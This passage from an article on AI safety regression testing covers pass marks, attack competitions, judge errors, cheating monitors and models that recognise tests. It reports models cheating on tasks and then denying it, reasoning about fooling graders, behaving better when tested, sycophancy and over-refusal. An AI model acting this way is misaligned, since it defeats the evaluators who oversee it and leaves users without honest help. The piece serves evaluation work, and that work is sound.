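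A regression test of this kind must have an absolute pass mark, so that passing means the model avoided the bad behavior. Its cases must also be hard enough that a model with a plausible regression would fail some of them. The evaluator can check the difficulty by running the test on older versions of the model or a deliberately weakened one.

A 98% win rate over an old model meets neither condition. A win shows only that the judge preferred the new answer, and a much worse answer can still beat a weak baseline.

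Suppose a test has 500 questions about drug doses, and a new model version gives dangerous answers to 6% of them, up from 1%. A direct count of failures rises from 5 to 30, a difference of more than four standard errors. If the old baseline is so poor that 80% of the newly dangerous answers still beat it, the win rate falls only from 98% to 97%, a difference of about one standard error. A sudden drop in the win rate to 80% would still be a useful warning, but many serious regressions would not cause a drop that large.

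Absolute tests can also become too easy. Petrova and Burden found that models scored close to the maximum on tests of whether they produce harmful content or hide capabilities. They note that current models may handle these situations well, or the scenarios may need improvement.

Letting people search for new weaknesses can keep tests difficult. Gray Swan draws its attacks from public competitions in which participants try to make models misbehave. In its November 2026 competition, 0.3% of attempts succeeded against GPT-6.1 Terra, the most resistant model, and 11.4% against Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, the least resistant. Even at 0.3%, an attacker who made 1,000 independent attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once.

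### Behaviors that nobody counts

A failure count covers only the behaviors the evaluator has defined. For example, OpenAI's release tests before the GPT-4o update did not count sycophancy.

Petrova and Burden found that models with high scores in one category tended to score well in the rest. But the relationship is too loose for one test to replace the others. According to Faisal, for example, Google's newest Gemini models cheated more often than the leading OpenAI and Anthropic models, although they were among the strongest in Gray Swan's test of indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads.

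Counting only harmful answers also rewards a model that refuses everything. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) therefore introduces an index that measures how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. An evaluator looking for regressions should report the rates of harmful answers and unnecessary refusals separately, because a fall in unnecessary refusals can offset a rise in harmful answers when the two are averaged.

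### Errors in judging failures

When failures are rare, even a small rate of false alarms can distort the count. Suppose 1% of transcripts contain a failure, and the judge catches 90% of these but also flags 1% of the good transcripts. It will flag about 1.9% of all transcripts, and more than half of the flags will be wrong. People can often check every flagged transcript because there are few of them, but they also need to read a sample of the others to estimate how many failures the judge missed.

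UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, used a language model to monitor its evaluations for cheating, which it defined as going outside the scope of the task or taking an action that the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms and tested it on known examples of cheating. Because the monitor may still miss some cases, the institute treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds. When a monitor finds no failures in 300 cases, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1.0% if it catches every failure and 1.2% if it catches 80% of them.

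Judges can agree that a model failed without agreeing on why. Petrova and Burden compared their judge, Claude Opus 4.5, with human raters on 50 scenarios, deliberately including many close calls. The judge and the raters gave the same verdict (pass, failure or borderline) in 70% of cases, but they rarely identified the same failure criteria (F1 score of 0.11). This judge's overall failure rate is therefore more trustworthy than its breakdown by type of mistake.

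*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds opportunities to cheat into programming tasks so that a program can detect whether an agent used one. This reduces the need for a judge and makes counts of the planted cheats more reliable, but an agent may also find a way to cheat that nobody planned.

Changing the detector can create or hide a regression. In October 2026, Arena switched from rules to a model judge for detecting failed commands. The rules had counted some correct tests and empty searches as failures and missed errors that other commands concealed. Many models' scores shifted after the switch. An evaluator who changes the judge should therefore apply the new one to stored transcripts from the old model version before comparing failure rates.

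### Models that recognize tests

A model may behave better when it recognizes a test than in ordinary use. The measured failure rate would then be too low, and adding more cases of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without correcting it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to game the alignment benchmarks that companies report.

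There is some direct evidence that models consider how they are scored. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) describes models that reason explicitly about fooling the grader. Reading a model's reasoning can help catch this, but asking the model afterwards is less reliable. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all five models in UK AISI's cyber tests cheated and that most would not admit it when asked.

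Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they do not enter training data, but a model may still recognize that a test situation is artificial. Real sessions largely avoid that problem, although they contain fewer dangerous situations and their content shifts as users' requests change. An evaluator can use deliberate tests to look for rare, serious failures and real sessions to check whether the model behaves the same way when it is not being tested.
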